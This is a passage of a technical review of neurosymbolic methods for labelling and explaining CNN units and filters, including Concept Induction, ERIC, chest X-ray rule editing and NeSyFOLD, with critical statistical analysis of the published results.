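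If the maximum is 10, the positive set starts at 8 and the negative set ends at 2. Rescaling the unit's activations leaves both sets unchanged, but a single unusual picture can change them. If one picture activated the unit at 20, the positive set would start at 16 and might contain only that picture.

Coverage is a poor guide to whether a label is right. With 10 positive and 990 negative pictures, an expression that fits no picture has a coverage of 0.99. Every unit's top expression in the study had a coverage of at least 0.96, including the expressions that failed badly on new pictures.

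### Dense units instead of filters

The labels belong to the 64 units of a dense (fully connected) layer near the network's output, so none of them describes a convolutional filter. The researchers chose this layer because their class hierarchy is better suited to objects than to the lines, colours and textures that earlier layers respond to.

The last convolutional block of ResNet50V2 produces 2,048 feature maps. A dense unit above them takes a weighted sum of the maps' averages if the network pools them globally, or of all their positions if it flattens them. Either way, the unit combines the output of many filters, as Net2Vec does, but with weights the network learned for its own task. The unit's label doesn't identify which filters are responsible, so it can't be used in a rule about filters.

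The group's terminology can obscure this. The tutorial *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues, defines a neuron as a unit in a feature map, but its image experiments label dense units too.

### Twenty confirmed labels

Fourteen of the 64 units stayed at zero for every picture, which left 50 to label. The researchers searched Google Images for each label and downloaded up to 200 pictures per label. They set a fifth of these aside and used the rest to measure two rates. The target activation rate is the share of pictures found with the unit's own label that activate the unit. The non-target activation rate is the share of pictures found with the other labels that activate it. A label counted as confirmed if its target rate was at least 80%, regardless of the non-target rate.

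Unit 1, for example, had the label "crosswalk". It activated for 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures, a target rate of 88.7%, and for 28.9% of non-target pictures. Most of the crosswalk pictures that did not activate it were computer-generated. The researchers suspect that other parts of roads activated it in the non-target pictures.

This test confirmed 20 of the 50 labels. The researchers then applied a Mann-Whitney U test to the pictures they had set aside. They ranked these pictures by activation and checked whether the target pictures ranked higher than chance would explain. Nineteen of the 20 labels passed, and "building", the label of unit 0, failed.

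The tutorial repeats the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and the SUN2012 collection of scenes. The researchers confirmed 32 of 64 labels, and 29 of those passed the statistical test. Six of the confirmed units were labelled "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten classes the network was trained to recognise. For units this close to the output, a label may just repeat a class name.

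The 2024 tables count a unit as activated when it reaches 80% of the maximum, but the group's later error-margin paper gives the same figures for any activation above zero, which fits the reported averages better. If the later paper is right, the researchers found the labels using strong activations but confirmed them using activations of any strength. A label can therefore describe the images that activate a unit most strongly and still be wrong for most of the images that activate it.

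Dalal and colleagues also tested labels from CLIP-Dissect and from GPT-4, a large language model that they gave the names of the objects in the positive and negative pictures. CLIP-Dissect's labels met the same 80% criterion for 8 units, and GPT-4's met it for 27. The researchers nevertheless rank Concept Induction first because 19 of its confirmed labels were distinct, compared with 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 14 for GPT-4. But having more distinct labels doesn't mean that each label fits its unit better.

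For some units, the result depends heavily on the labelling method. Concept Induction labelled unit 20 "fire hydrant", but only 5.7% of hydrant pictures activated it, compared with 13.2% of other pictures. GPT-4 labelled the same unit "street scene", and 68.9% of street scene pictures activated it, compared with 14.3% of others. The unit was therefore responding to something recognisable that "fire hydrant" did not describe. For unit 1, "street scene" did about as well as "crosswalk" (92.1% and 29.9%), so the test doesn't establish which label describes the unit.

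### When an active unit is weak evidence

As the INVERT example with a rare concept showed, a unit can be on for nearly all the pictures that fit its label and still be on mostly for pictures that don't. With target rate $t$, non-target rate $n$ and a share $\pi$ of pictures that fit the label, the probability that the label is right is

$$P(\text{label fits}\mid\text{unit on})=\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi+n\,(1-\pi)}.$$

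The last column of the table is based on the assumption that one picture in ten fits the label. The rates come from Dalal and colleagues' first set of web pictures.

| Label | Target rate | Non-target rate | Ratio | Right when the unit is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open fireplace and coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 5.4 | 38% |
| Crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 3.1 | 25% |
| Building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 1.2 | 12% |
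| Central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Fire hydrant | 5.7% | 13.2% | 0.4 | 5% |

"Building" has a slightly higher target rate than "crosswalk", but its unit turning on raises the probability of a building only from 10% to 12%. "Central reservation" has the highest target rate in the table, yet its unit turning on is even weaker evidence of a central reservation. The label passed the Mann-Whitney test because the pictures that fit it activated the unit more strongly. Recording only whether the unit is on or off discards that difference.

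The off state can be more informative than the on state. When the central-reservation unit is off, the probability of a central reservation falls from 10% to about 3%. The label would then better support a rule that uses the negated literal than one that requires the unit to be on.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured non-target rates at several activation levels and called them error margins. (The tutorial uses that term for the difference between the target and non-target rates.) For the unit labelled "building", 72.3% of non-target pictures activated it at all, 39.6% activated it above 20% of its maximum, 12.0% above 40%, and 2.3% above 60%.

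A higher threshold therefore produces far fewer false alarms, but it must miss some buildings. The researchers report target rates only for activation above zero, so their figures don't show whether a higher threshold gives better evidence. If the target rate at the 40% level were 15%, the ratio would still be only about 1.2.

They also misinterpret error margins. For "buffet", 12.4% of non-target pictures exceed 20% of the unit's maximum activation, and they conclude that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the probability that the unit exceeds this threshold when a picture shows no buffet. If one picture in 100 shows a buffet, the formula above implies that about 94% of detections would be wrong, even if 83.6% of buffet pictures exceeded the threshold, which is the share that activate the unit at all.

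The researchers rechecked the margins on 1,050 ADE20K pictures after paying people to add missing annotations. For activation above zero, the new rates were often much lower. The rate for unit 0's label, "building and dome", fell from 78.2% to 26.2%. One likely reason is that a web search for "skyscraper" returns pictures of buildings, which the first test would have counted as non-targets for "building". The rate for "open fireplace and coffee table", however, rose from 16.4% to 26.1%.

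At higher thresholds, the check is less reassuring. The hypothesis was that rates are higher on web pictures than on ADE20K, so the web rates give a safe upper estimate. The researchers count 23 of 33 labels as confirmed at the 60% level, but 11 of those 23 had a higher rate on ADE20K. At the 40% level, they also count "crosswalk" as confirmed, although its rate rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. For the labels confirmed at the 60% level, taken together, the paper's main text gives a p-value below 0.05, but its appendix gives 0.058.

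Combining units distinguishes target from non-target pictures better than relying on one. Unit 22, labelled "skyscraper", was active for 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of non-target pictures. Requiring four related units to be active together lowered these rates to 80.6% and 13.1%, so the ratio between them rose from 1.8 to 6.2. This requirement is a rule with four positive literals, and each condition removes some false alarms. The researchers combined only units with related labels, since 64 units have 2⁶⁴ possible subsets.

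### Scores that overlook a bad label

A search engine returns whatever it associates with a phrase, so the test pictures may not fit the label well. *CoSy* (2024) instead uses an image generator to produce pictures from the label. This gives more control, but a unit may respond differently to generated images than to photographs, as unit 1 seemed to do with crosswalks.

Whichever pictures a researcher uses, the score must also change when a label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes sanity checks that deliberately corrupt the concept annotations, and reports that many common scores barely change. To see why this can happen, suppose a unit is on for exactly 100 of 10,000 pictures, and those are the only ones with a crosswalk. One check deletes the crosswalk annotation from 50 of them. A second check restores those annotations and adds false ones to 100 other pictures.

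| Score | Correct annotations | Half deleted | 100 false ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target rate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Non-target rate | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share of active pictures with the annotation | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Deleting annotations simulates a label that is too narrow, and adding false ones simulates a label that is too broad. The target rate fails the deletion check because it leaves out pictures that activate the unit but lack the annotation. The share of activating pictures that have the annotation fails the addition check because it leaves out annotated pictures that don't activate the unit. Accuracy hardly changes in either check because 9,800 pictures neither have the annotation nor activate the unit. ECII's coverage is this kind of accuracy. AUC,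 which measures the same ranking as the Mann-Whitney test, falls when false annotations are added but barely changes when annotations are deleted. Only IoU and correlation fall clearly in both checks.

Dalal and colleagues' criterion of an 80% target rate can't detect a label that is too narrow. If a unit responds to roads in general, pictures of crosswalks will activate it, so "crosswalk" will meet the criterion. The non-target rate can reveal the mistake, but only if the pictures for enough of the other labels include roads.

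### A concept in a layer and a concept in a unit

A concept can be easy to read from a layer even if no single unit represents it. Suppose two units have activations (5, 4) for one picture with a hydrant and (2, 1) for another, and (4, 5) and (1, 2) for two pictures without one. No threshold on either unit separates the pictures with a hydrant from those without, but the first activation minus the second is always 1 with a hydrant and −1 without.

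For each concept, Dalal and colleagues also trained a classifier on all 64 activations to distinguish pictures with the concept from pictures without it. On new pictures, a linear classifier for fire hydrants was 92.5% accurate and a nonlinear one was 96.3% accurate, yet the unit labelled "fire hydrant" was on for only 5.7% of hydrant pictures. Across 69 concepts, both kinds of classifier averaged about 91.5% accuracy.

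These accuracies don't show that the network represents hydrants as such. Hydrants usually stand beside streets, so a layer trained to recognise streets could provide enough information to pick out most hydrant pictures.

The mapping networks of de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, the small classifiers that predicted concepts such as "passenger car" from a train classifier's activations, also take the activations of a whole group of units as input. Each predicts one concept from an ontology and has either a single unit or three layers of ten, five and one units. The larger version can capture nonlinear combinations, which the researchers consider necessary for many human concepts.

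The ontology allows a precise definition of when a concept is relevant to the network's task. Concept $C_1$ is relevant to $C_2$ if some set of facts does not imply $C_2$ on its own but does once $C_1$ is added, without contradiction. For example, every train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is type A. Knowing only that a train has a passenger car doesn't settle whether it is type A, but learning that it also has a reinforced car does, so "reinforced car" is relevant to type A.

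Relevance predicted fairly well which concepts the mapping networks could extract, with some exceptions. "Long wagon" was relevant to type B but harder to extract, which the researchers explain by saying that other concepts the network had learned made it redundant. "Long train" was not relevant to type C, but a mapping network could extract it because most type C trains in the pictures were long. The main network had probably learned this pattern from the dataset, although it is not part of the class definition.

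A small classifier might also learn a concept with little help from the main network. To test this, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained convolutional networks, chosen from 22 designs, to recognise the same concepts directly from the pictures, using the same amounts of labelled data as for the mapping networks. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially when there were few labelled examples. The concepts were evidently easier to learn from the activations than from the pixels, which is better evidence of the main network's contribution than high accuracy alone.

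A logical reasoner can then use the detected concepts and the ontology to justify the network's answer, for example that a train is type A because it has a reinforced car and a passenger car. But the reasoner applies the researchers' definitions, and the network may have reached the same answer in another way. Removing units, as Bau and colleagues did with filters, would test more directly what the network relies on.

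### Concept Induction on convolutional channels

In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) applied the method to convolutional layers instead of dense units. They averaged each feature map to get one number per picture, and analysed 50 channels in each of three layers in four networks that classified crops, weeds, flowers and plant diseases. The group had earlier found that such networks can often classify a picture from a 20 × 20 pixel patch of mostly background, so they used these patches to study what the channels respond to.

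No one had annotated objects in the patches, so the labels came from measurements of edges, texture and shape. The researchers divided the range of each measurement into intervals and built each label from the intervals that a patch's values fall into. A condition such as "one of seven texture measurements lies between 0.105 and 0.150" is precise, but most readers would need it explained.

They chose the labels using 70% of the patches and tested them on the other 30%. A label counted as validated if it passed a Mann-Whitney test and its Cliff's delta was at least 0.33 in absolute value. Cliff's delta is the probability that a patch with the label activates the channel more strongly than one without it, minus the probability of the reverse. Without ties, it equals 2 × AUC − 1, so a delta of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.67. A label can therefore be validated even if the patch without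 it activates the channel more strongly in about a third of the pairs compared.

Of 105,000 combinations of a channel and a family of measurements, 48,013 reached the statistical test and 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of the total. The average pass rate for tested labels was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in the next layers and 12.0% in the deepest.

Part of this decline comes from the design of the experiment. The researchers asked Claude, a language model, which families of measurements to test in which layers, and the two most successful families, edges and Gabor textures, were tested only in the middle layers. But Tamura texture, which measures properties such as coarseness and contrast, was tested at all three depths and also declined, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%, so simple visual measurements probably do describe deep channels less well. Even a validated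 label applies only to small patches enlarged to fill the network's input, and the same channel may respond to something else in a whole picture.

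## A logic program over on/off filters: ERIC

The labelling methods so far start with a filter and look for words that fit it. ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions), by Townsend and colleagues at Fujitsu Laboratories of Europe, instead starts by reducing every filter in a layer to a bit. It then learns rules that predict the network's answer from the bits, and only afterwards names the filters that appear in the rules.

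### From feature maps to rules

ERIC takes a network that has finished training and doesn't change it. The researchers choose a layer, which they call the logical entry point, and replace everything above it with rules. For a single layer, the steps are:

1. Run the network on the training pictures and record each filter's feature map. If the layer feeds a pooling layer, use the pooled map instead.
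2. Compute the L1 norm of every map. The filter's threshold is the mean of its norms over the $n$ training pictures:

$$\theta_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert A_{i,k}\rVert_1.$$

3. Count the filter as on for a picture if its norm exceeds $\theta_k$, and as off otherwise.
4. Grow a decision tree that predicts the network's class from these bits.
5. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, and merge rules where possible.
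6. For each filter in the rules, look at the ten training pictures with the largest norms and write down what they have in common.

The researchers chose the L1 norm because it gave higher fidelity than the L2 norm in early tests.

With a mean threshold, how often a filter is on depends on how its norms are distributed. If a filter's norms on five pictures are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 16, the mean is 4 and the filter is on for one picture. If they are 2, 14, 14, 15 and 15, the mean is 12 and it is on for four. The threshold also depends on the mix of training pictures. Adding many pictures of forests would raise it for a filter that responds to trees, so the filter could switch from on to off for a picture even though neither the picture nor the network had changed.

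Each filter gives the tree two literals, one for on and one for off, so a layer of 512 filters provides 1,024. The tree algorithm resembles C4.5, a standard method, but chooses its splits by the Gini index, which gave slightly higher fidelity than C4.5's usual criterion. For a group of pictures in which class $y$ has a share $p_y$, the index is

$$1-\sum_y p_y^2.$$

It is zero when all the pictures belong to one class. Here is an invented example with twelve pictures and two filters, named in advance for convenience:

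| Grass filter | Crowd filter | Street | Forest | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| off | on | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The index starts at 0.67. Splitting on the grass filter lowers it to 0.42, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size, and splitting on the crowd filter lowers it to 0.44. The tree therefore splits on grass first and on crowd second, which gives three rules:

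$$\text{grass}\rightarrow\text{desert},\qquad \text{crowd}\wedge\neg\text{grass}\rightarrow\text{street},\qquad \neg\text{crowd}\wedge\neg\text{grass}\rightarrow\text{forest}.$$

They match the network on ten of the twelve pictures. Where a leaf holds several classes, the rule names the most common one.

The classes in the table are the network's predictions, not the correct labels, because ERIC aims to copy the network. The tree stops growing at a chosen depth, or when a new branch would hold less than a fraction $\alpha$ of its parent's pictures. If two neighbouring leaves end in the same class, the condition that separates them makes no difference, so ERIC merges $A\wedge B\rightarrow C$ and $A\wedge\neg B\rightarrow C$ into $A\rightarrow C$.

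### Road scenes

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on five kinds of road scene from the Places365 dataset: desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. They trained a separate VGG16 from scratch for each of the ten possible combinations of three classes. They then tried entry points from layer 8 to layer 13 and tree depths from one to five. The table shows test accuracy for the setting that did best on the validation images, layer 13 and depth five. The last column gives the number of distinct literals in each program.

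| Scenes | Network | Rules | Loss (points) | Number of rules | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 0.1 | 36 | 48 |
| Driveway, forest, highway | 83.0% | 81.0% | 2.0 | 31 | 47 |
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 4.4 | 25 | 33 |
| Desert, highway, street | 86.2% | 78.7% | 7.5 | 36 | 42 |
| Desert, driveway, forest | 90.2% | 81.6% | 8.6 | 31 | 50 |
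| Desert, driveway, highway | 83.6% | 75.0% | 8.6 | 32 | 44 |
| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 10.1 | 36 | 47 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 15.5 | 34 | 56 |
| Desert, driveway, street | 93.3% | 76.1% | 17.2 | 34 | 44 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 21.3 | 33 | 47 |

The average loss is 9.5 points. The best program, for desert, forest and street, has 25 rules with about five conditions each, so a patient reader could read it in a few minutes.

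In the first row, the rules lost only 0.1 points relative to the network mainly because the network had overfitted. On the training pictures, the network was 95.0% accurate and the rules 85.0%. On new pictures, the network did much worse, while the rules lost less than four points. The paper's table doesn't report fidelity, but the two accuracies limit its possible range. Fidelity must be between 85.0% and 95.6% for the best program, and between 62.9% and 99.9% for desert, forest and highway.

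Townsend and colleagues write that the accuracy of the rules correlates with that of the network, based on averages over all the depths and layers they tried. At the setting in the table, the correlation across the ten combinations is only about 0.16, so a more accurate network does not reliably produce more accurate rules.

All three combinations that include both driveways and streets lose at least ten points, although the network handles them well. With 512 bits, the ceiling on fidelity is probably close to 100% on the training pictures, yet the extracted rules for driveway, forest and street were only 73.4% accurate on them, compared with 97.9% for the network. Much of the loss must therefore come from keeping the tree small rather than from the thresholds. The researchers didn't grow a tree of the same depth over the real-valued norms, which would have shown how much accuracy the thresholds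 lose.

### Depth, layers and chains

Accuracy, fidelity and program size all rose with tree depth. The greatest depth tested was five, so deeper trees might have copied the networks better, but with longer rules.

Both measures also tended to rise at later layers, as expected, since the rules replace fewer layers there. Layer 10 was an exception, with a spike above its neighbours. In VGG16, layers 10 and 13 both feed max-pooling layers, and the researchers suggest that pooling before binarisation may help.

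The maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) from the first section show how pooling before binarising could matter. Their L1 norms are equal, but 2 × 2 max-pooling reduces them to single values of 8 and 2. After pooling, the L1 norm can distinguish one strong response from several weak ones, and the next layer receives the strong response. This is only a plausible mechanism, because Townsend and colleagues don't report a controlled test that binarises layer 10 once before pooling and once after it, with everything else unchanged.

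ERIC can also describe several layers at once. It then grows trees for the filters as well as for the classes, with rules such as

$$\text{on}_3\wedge\neg\,\text{on}_6\wedge\text{on}_7\rightarrow\text{on}'_2,$$

where the filters on the left belong to one layer and the filter on the right to the next. For a new picture, the program computes real bits only at the entry point and infers all later ones. A filter counts as off unless some rule turns it on.

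Starting from layer 13, the researchers added one layer at a time down to layer 8. They raised $\alpha$ from 1% to 10% to keep the number of rules manageable, but the program still grew exponentially. Accuracy fell with each added layer, which they attribute to the information lost by turning more filters into bits. Errors can also build up from layer to layer. If each inferred bit were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five bits in a five-condition rule would be right only 59% of the time.

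### Crowd and no grass, therefore street

The best program uses 33 literals, so at most 33 of the layer's 512 filters need a name. Townsend and colleagues show eleven filters that they named by eye. Three respond mainly to streets (walls, cars and crowds) and three to desert roads (cliffs, bends in the road and patches of grass). The other five respond mostly to forests and were harder to tell apart. The researchers named one for tree trunks, another for tree tops, and a third "grey" because some of its pictures have large grey areas.

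They could not find a name for filter 269. Several of its top pictures have something in the middle, but it is a car in two of them, a lake in one and planks of wood in another. They called the filter "TreesMisc" as a placeholder and suggested that it may respond to a regularity that people don't notice.

With these names, the shortest published rule reads

$$\text{crowd}\wedge\neg\text{grass}\rightarrow\text{street}.$$

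This rule is reasonable for the network's task, which was only to choose between streets, forest roads and desert roads, because people are much rarer in the other two. It would be a poor general definition of a street, since crowds also gather on beaches and some empty streets have lawns. Under another rule, an image is "desert" if it has grass but no tree trunks, tree tops or TreesMisc. This works because, in this dataset, grass without trees occurs mainly beside desert roads.

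The negated literal "no grass" means that the grass filter's norm is at or below its training average, so a picture can contain some grass and still meet the condition. "Less grass than usual" would be a better translation, and the same applies to the other negated literals. For example, the program classified a forest road as a desert road, using the rule about grass without trees, although trees are plainly visible in the picture. The researchers suspect there were too few trees to turn on the tree filters.

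The network made the same mistake as the program on that picture and on two others that the researchers discuss. Both called a street with many trees and no animals a forest, and both called a forest with people and no grass a street. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the program copies the network than shared correct answers are, because any two accurate classifiers agree on most pictures. But three selected pictures are too few to show that it does. With three classes, two classifiers that are both wrong about a picture will give the same wrong answer half the time by chance.

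ERIC's results give much stronger evidence that the bits predict the class than that the words describe the bits. The predictions were tested on new pictures, with the results shown in the table, but the only evidence for the words is the ten pictures behind each name. A rule set's accuracy isn't evidence that its names are right, because swapping "crowd" and "grass" throughout the program would leave every prediction unchanged.

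The ten pictures are also a poor sample of the "on" state. If a filter is above its mean for 1,000 of 3,000 training pictures, its name comes from the strongest 1% of the pictures it has to describe. La Rosa and colleagues found that a filter's concept often changes with the strength of its activations, and when Dalal and colleagues tested labels on new pictures, some units were on for most of the pictures that didn't fit their labels. Nobody has run a comparable test on ERIC's road-scene names. The paper is also inconsistent about rule 7. Its text gives the rule as "grey, tree tops and animal, therefore forest", but in its list of rules, rule 7 has five conditions and the conclusion "street".

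Townsend and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that their argument depends on the filters responding to different sets of pictures, not on what the filters are named. In Research Outreach's *Understanding neural networks with neural-symbolic integration* (2021), they add that two filters may respond to concepts too similar for the eye to distinguish, and that a filter may respond to something no human language has a word for. They hoped to automate the naming, and a later system, NeSyFOLD, did so.

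### Words for both sides of the threshold

A name based on the pictures that activate a filter most strongly describes only the positive literal. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) also looked at the pictures that activate a filter least. They plotted the filter's norm for every training picture, marked the mean, and compared the pictures with the highest norms to those with the lowest.

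To find where in the pictures to look, they combined the filter's feature maps for the ten pictures that activated it most strongly into one heat map, which they call a kernel fingerprint. This works only if the pictures are aligned. The jaw is always in roughly the same place in front-facing portraits, but a crowd or a tree can appear anywhere in a road scene.

They demonstrated the method on a network that sorted portraits into male and female. One filter's heat map covered the lower jaw. The portraits with the highest norms had angular jaws and those with the lowest had round ones, so they read the positive literal as "angular jaw" and the negated one as "round jaw". One rule for "female" combines a round jaw, shallow cheeks and a prominent brow ridge. Descriptions like "round jaw" are easier to picture than "no angular jaw", but they are based on portraits with extreme norms, while the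 threshold lies in the middle. The rule therefore treats a portrait just below the threshold as having a round jaw, even though its jaw is ordinary.

The choice of words also depends on what the researchers expected to find. They support their reading with earlier research in which the jaw, brows and chin strongly affected whether people saw a face as male or female. Another decision tree, in their appendix, uses only the dataset's notes on make-up and accessories and was 94.1% accurate, slightly above the network's 93.0%. Make-up and accessories were therefore enough to do the task, and a filter for "arched brow" might respond partly to shaped or drawn eyebrows. Ngan and colleagues say the filters don't match the make-up notes closely, but give no measurement.

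They then applied the method to chest X-rays. One group of networks distinguished healthy chests from chests with pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and another distinguished healthy chests from chests with COVID-19. For each disease, they trained the networks on 400 X-rays. Each rule had at most three conditions, so each tree could have at most eight rules. The X-ray results are averages over several networks.

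| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Fidelity on the X-rays is very high for such small trees. But each network had to separate only two classes, and the researchers trained the networks with Elite BackProp, which ties each class to a few strongly active filters. The figures are therefore not directly comparable with those for road scenes.

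Ngan and colleagues grouped the X-ray heat maps by similarity and matched the groups to parts of the chest, such as the area around the heart. About two thirds of the heat maps for pleural effusion did not clearly match any part, and the researchers called this group "redundant".

Getting the sign of a literal right matters more here than with portraits. One rule for "healthy" requires a filter called DH to be on and two others off. According to the rule's figure caption, DH stands for blunting of the angles at the bottom of the lungs, a common sign of effusion. A reader who relied on the caption would take a sign of disease as evidence of health. In the appendix, high values of DH instead go with clear lung edges, which fits the rule.

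### Greyness as a sign of disease

One rule in the COVID-19 trees diagnoses COVID-19 when a filter called MC is off and two other filters indicate haze near the lower spine and around the edges of the lungs. The plot for MC separated healthy and infected chests well, but its strongest and weakest images unexpectedly differed in ways that had nothing to do with lungs. The strongest were sharp, with black backgrounds, and the weakest were grey.

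The healthy X-rays came from one collection and the COVID-19 X-rays from another, so greyness was a clue to a picture's source. The researchers knew that combining collections was risky and had screened the pictures by hand, but the difference in greyness remained. The accuracy of 98.6% did not reveal the problem, and neither did the fidelity of 99.7%, since rules that copy a network well also copy its shortcuts. Inspecting the filters in a short rule set did reveal it, which is the best argument for ERIC in any of these studies.

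It is less clear how much the network depended on greyness. MC belonged to the "redundant" group, and switching off that whole group barely changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. Other filters may also have detected the greyness, or the networks may have had enough other evidence. Either way, a filter's presence in a rule doesn't show that the network needs it, because the tree picks whichever bit separates the classes best, even if many other filters provide similar information.

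Switching off filters tests this directly. In the effusion networks, the researchers could switch off 60–70% of the filters at random without lowering accuracy. When they switched off the two groups for the middle of the chest and the angles beside the heart, accuracy fell to chance. This is stronger evidence for the region labels than the rules are, because it shows that the filters grouped under those labels matter jointly.

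### A doctor edits the rules

No clinician took part in the 2022 study. In the follow-up, *From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024), a medical professional reviewed a tree for pleural effusion and changed it.

To label the filters, the researchers first trained a separate network to find nine parts of the chest. They counted a match when a filter's active area and a part had an IoU above 0.5. They labeled a filter with the part it matched most often if it matched that part in more than 70% of the pictures. Only 19% of the 512 filters qualified.

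ERIC's original tree used five filters. One was for the upper mediastinum, the space between the lungs above the heart, and one for the heart's outline. Two were for a collarbone, and the fifth had no label. The medical professional saw no meaningful connection between the last three and effusion, removed them, and added filters for the left and right hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter each lung. The four filters in the new tree have these meanings:

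| Filter | Part of the chest | On | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET | Upper mediastinum | Fork of the windpipe visible | Hazy, uniform |
| QN | Heart | Outline obscured | Outline clear |
| QT | Left hilum | Vessels and ribs visible | Hazy |
| AE | Right hilum | Vessels and ribs visible | Hazy |

For three of the filters, off is the sign of disease, and for QN it is on. The examples in the paper use four rules:

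$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{ET}\wedge\neg\text{QN}&\rightarrow\text{healthy}\\
\neg\text{ET}\wedge\text{QT}\wedge\text{AE}&\rightarrow\text{healthy}\\
\neg\text{ET}\wedge\neg\text{QT}&\rightarrow\text{effusion}\\
\neg\text{ET}\wedge\text{QT}\wedge\neg\text{AE}&\rightarrow\text{effusion}
\end{aligned}
$$

They cover every picture except those with both ET and QN on. In the next table, sensitivity is the share of effusions that a classifier recognises, and specificity is the share of healthy chests it recognises.

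| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Original tree | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Edited tree | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Edited tree, another heart filter | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Tree of filters that match no part | 48.5% | 64.0% | – |

*Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023) gives the accuracy of the first two trees as 94.5% and 94.8%. All these figures appear to come from the training pictures, which included 200 of each class, because 93.0% and 96.0% correspond to exactly 186 and 192 out of 200. The 80 validation pictures included 40 of each class, so a single tree's sensitivity on them would have to be a multiple of 2.5%, which rules out 93.0%. On this reading, the editing gained one correct answer in 400, and the table doesn't show how the trees would perform on new patients.

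The same editing lowered the number of pictures on which the tree and the network agree from 393 to 388. The edited tree classifies at least as well as the original and uses parts of the chest that a doctor can discuss, but it is a slightly worse explanation of the network, which has not changed and may still respond to whatever the collarbone filters respond to. The unedited tree is therefore the better one to read when looking for other filters like the greyness filter.

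The similar scores of the first three trees also show that a network has no unique rule set. Replacing one heart filter with another changed fidelity by only 0.2 points. A rule such as "fork of the windpipe visible and heart outline clear, therefore healthy" is one of several short summaries that fit the network about equally well, so it can't be treated as a record of the steps the network took to reach its answer.

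Unlabelled filters, those without a clinical meaning, carry plenty of information, but it is spread over so many of them that a tree with three conditions per rule can't capture it. When Ngan and colleagues switched off every labelled filter, the remaining 81% still classified 93.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 94.3% for the labelled filters alone and 96.2% for the full network. These results are evidence against their suggestion, based on the poor scores in the last row, that unlabelled filters may have learned nothing relevant and could be ignored. The last row also used only filters that matched a part of the chest in fewer than five pictures, so its scores are weak evidence about unlabelled filters in general.

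As the 2022 study notes, effusion often blunts the angles at the bottom of the lungs. Doctors would expect the edited tree to include this sign, but it has no filter for these angles. With only the filters for these angles and the collarbones switched on, the network was right 54.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. It seems to recognise effusion mostly from haze higher up. A tree can omit the most familiar evidence even when every filter in it is clinically relevant.

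The descriptions in this study have better support than names based on ten pictures. The researchers used software to measure image texture and checked which measurements varied with a filter's norm. For the heart filter QN, the closest match was joint entropy, a measure of how irregular neighbouring pixels are. High norms went with low entropy, which fits the description "obscured", because fluid makes the area look uniform. This check covers the whole range of norms, including values near the threshold. But Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024) report in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* that joint entropy was the best of 93 measurements, and the best of 93 will often look good by chance. They also place the two collarbone filters on the left, whereas the other 2024 paper places them on the right, so one of the papers contains an error that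 accuracy and fidelity scores could not reveal.

The same paper describes a way to make the network follow the doctor's choice. The researchers trained a smaller student network, with 14.7 million trainable parameters instead of 33.6 million, to imitate the original. It has a narrow layer with one filter for each of the four the doctor accepted. Everything above that layer depends only on those four filters, so removing a filter from the doctor's list also removes it from the classifier. However, the student's filters still pass on complete feature maps, while the doctor approved a tree that uses one bit from each.

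## Automatic labels for rules: NeSyFOLD and POEM

People chose the names in ERIC's rules by looking at ten pictures per filter. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) automated this step. Like ERIC, it binarises the last convolutional layer and learns rules over the bits, but it uses a different threshold and rule learner. POEM, another system that names filters automatically, also checks whether the named thing is in each picture.

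### A threshold that includes the spread

NeSyFOLD takes the L2 norm of each feature map. If $\bar a_k$ is the mean of filter $k$'s norms over the training pictures and $\sigma_k$ is their standard deviation, the threshold is

$$\theta_k = 0.6\,\bar a_k + 0.7\,\sigma_k.$$

Suppose a filter has norms of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on five pictures. A threshold at the mean, as in ERIC, would be 4, and the picture with norm 4 would count as off because a norm has to exceed the threshold. The standard deviation is about 1.41, so NeSyFOLD's threshold is 2.4 + 0.99 = 3.39 and the same picture counts as on. Here is the same calculation for two more filters:

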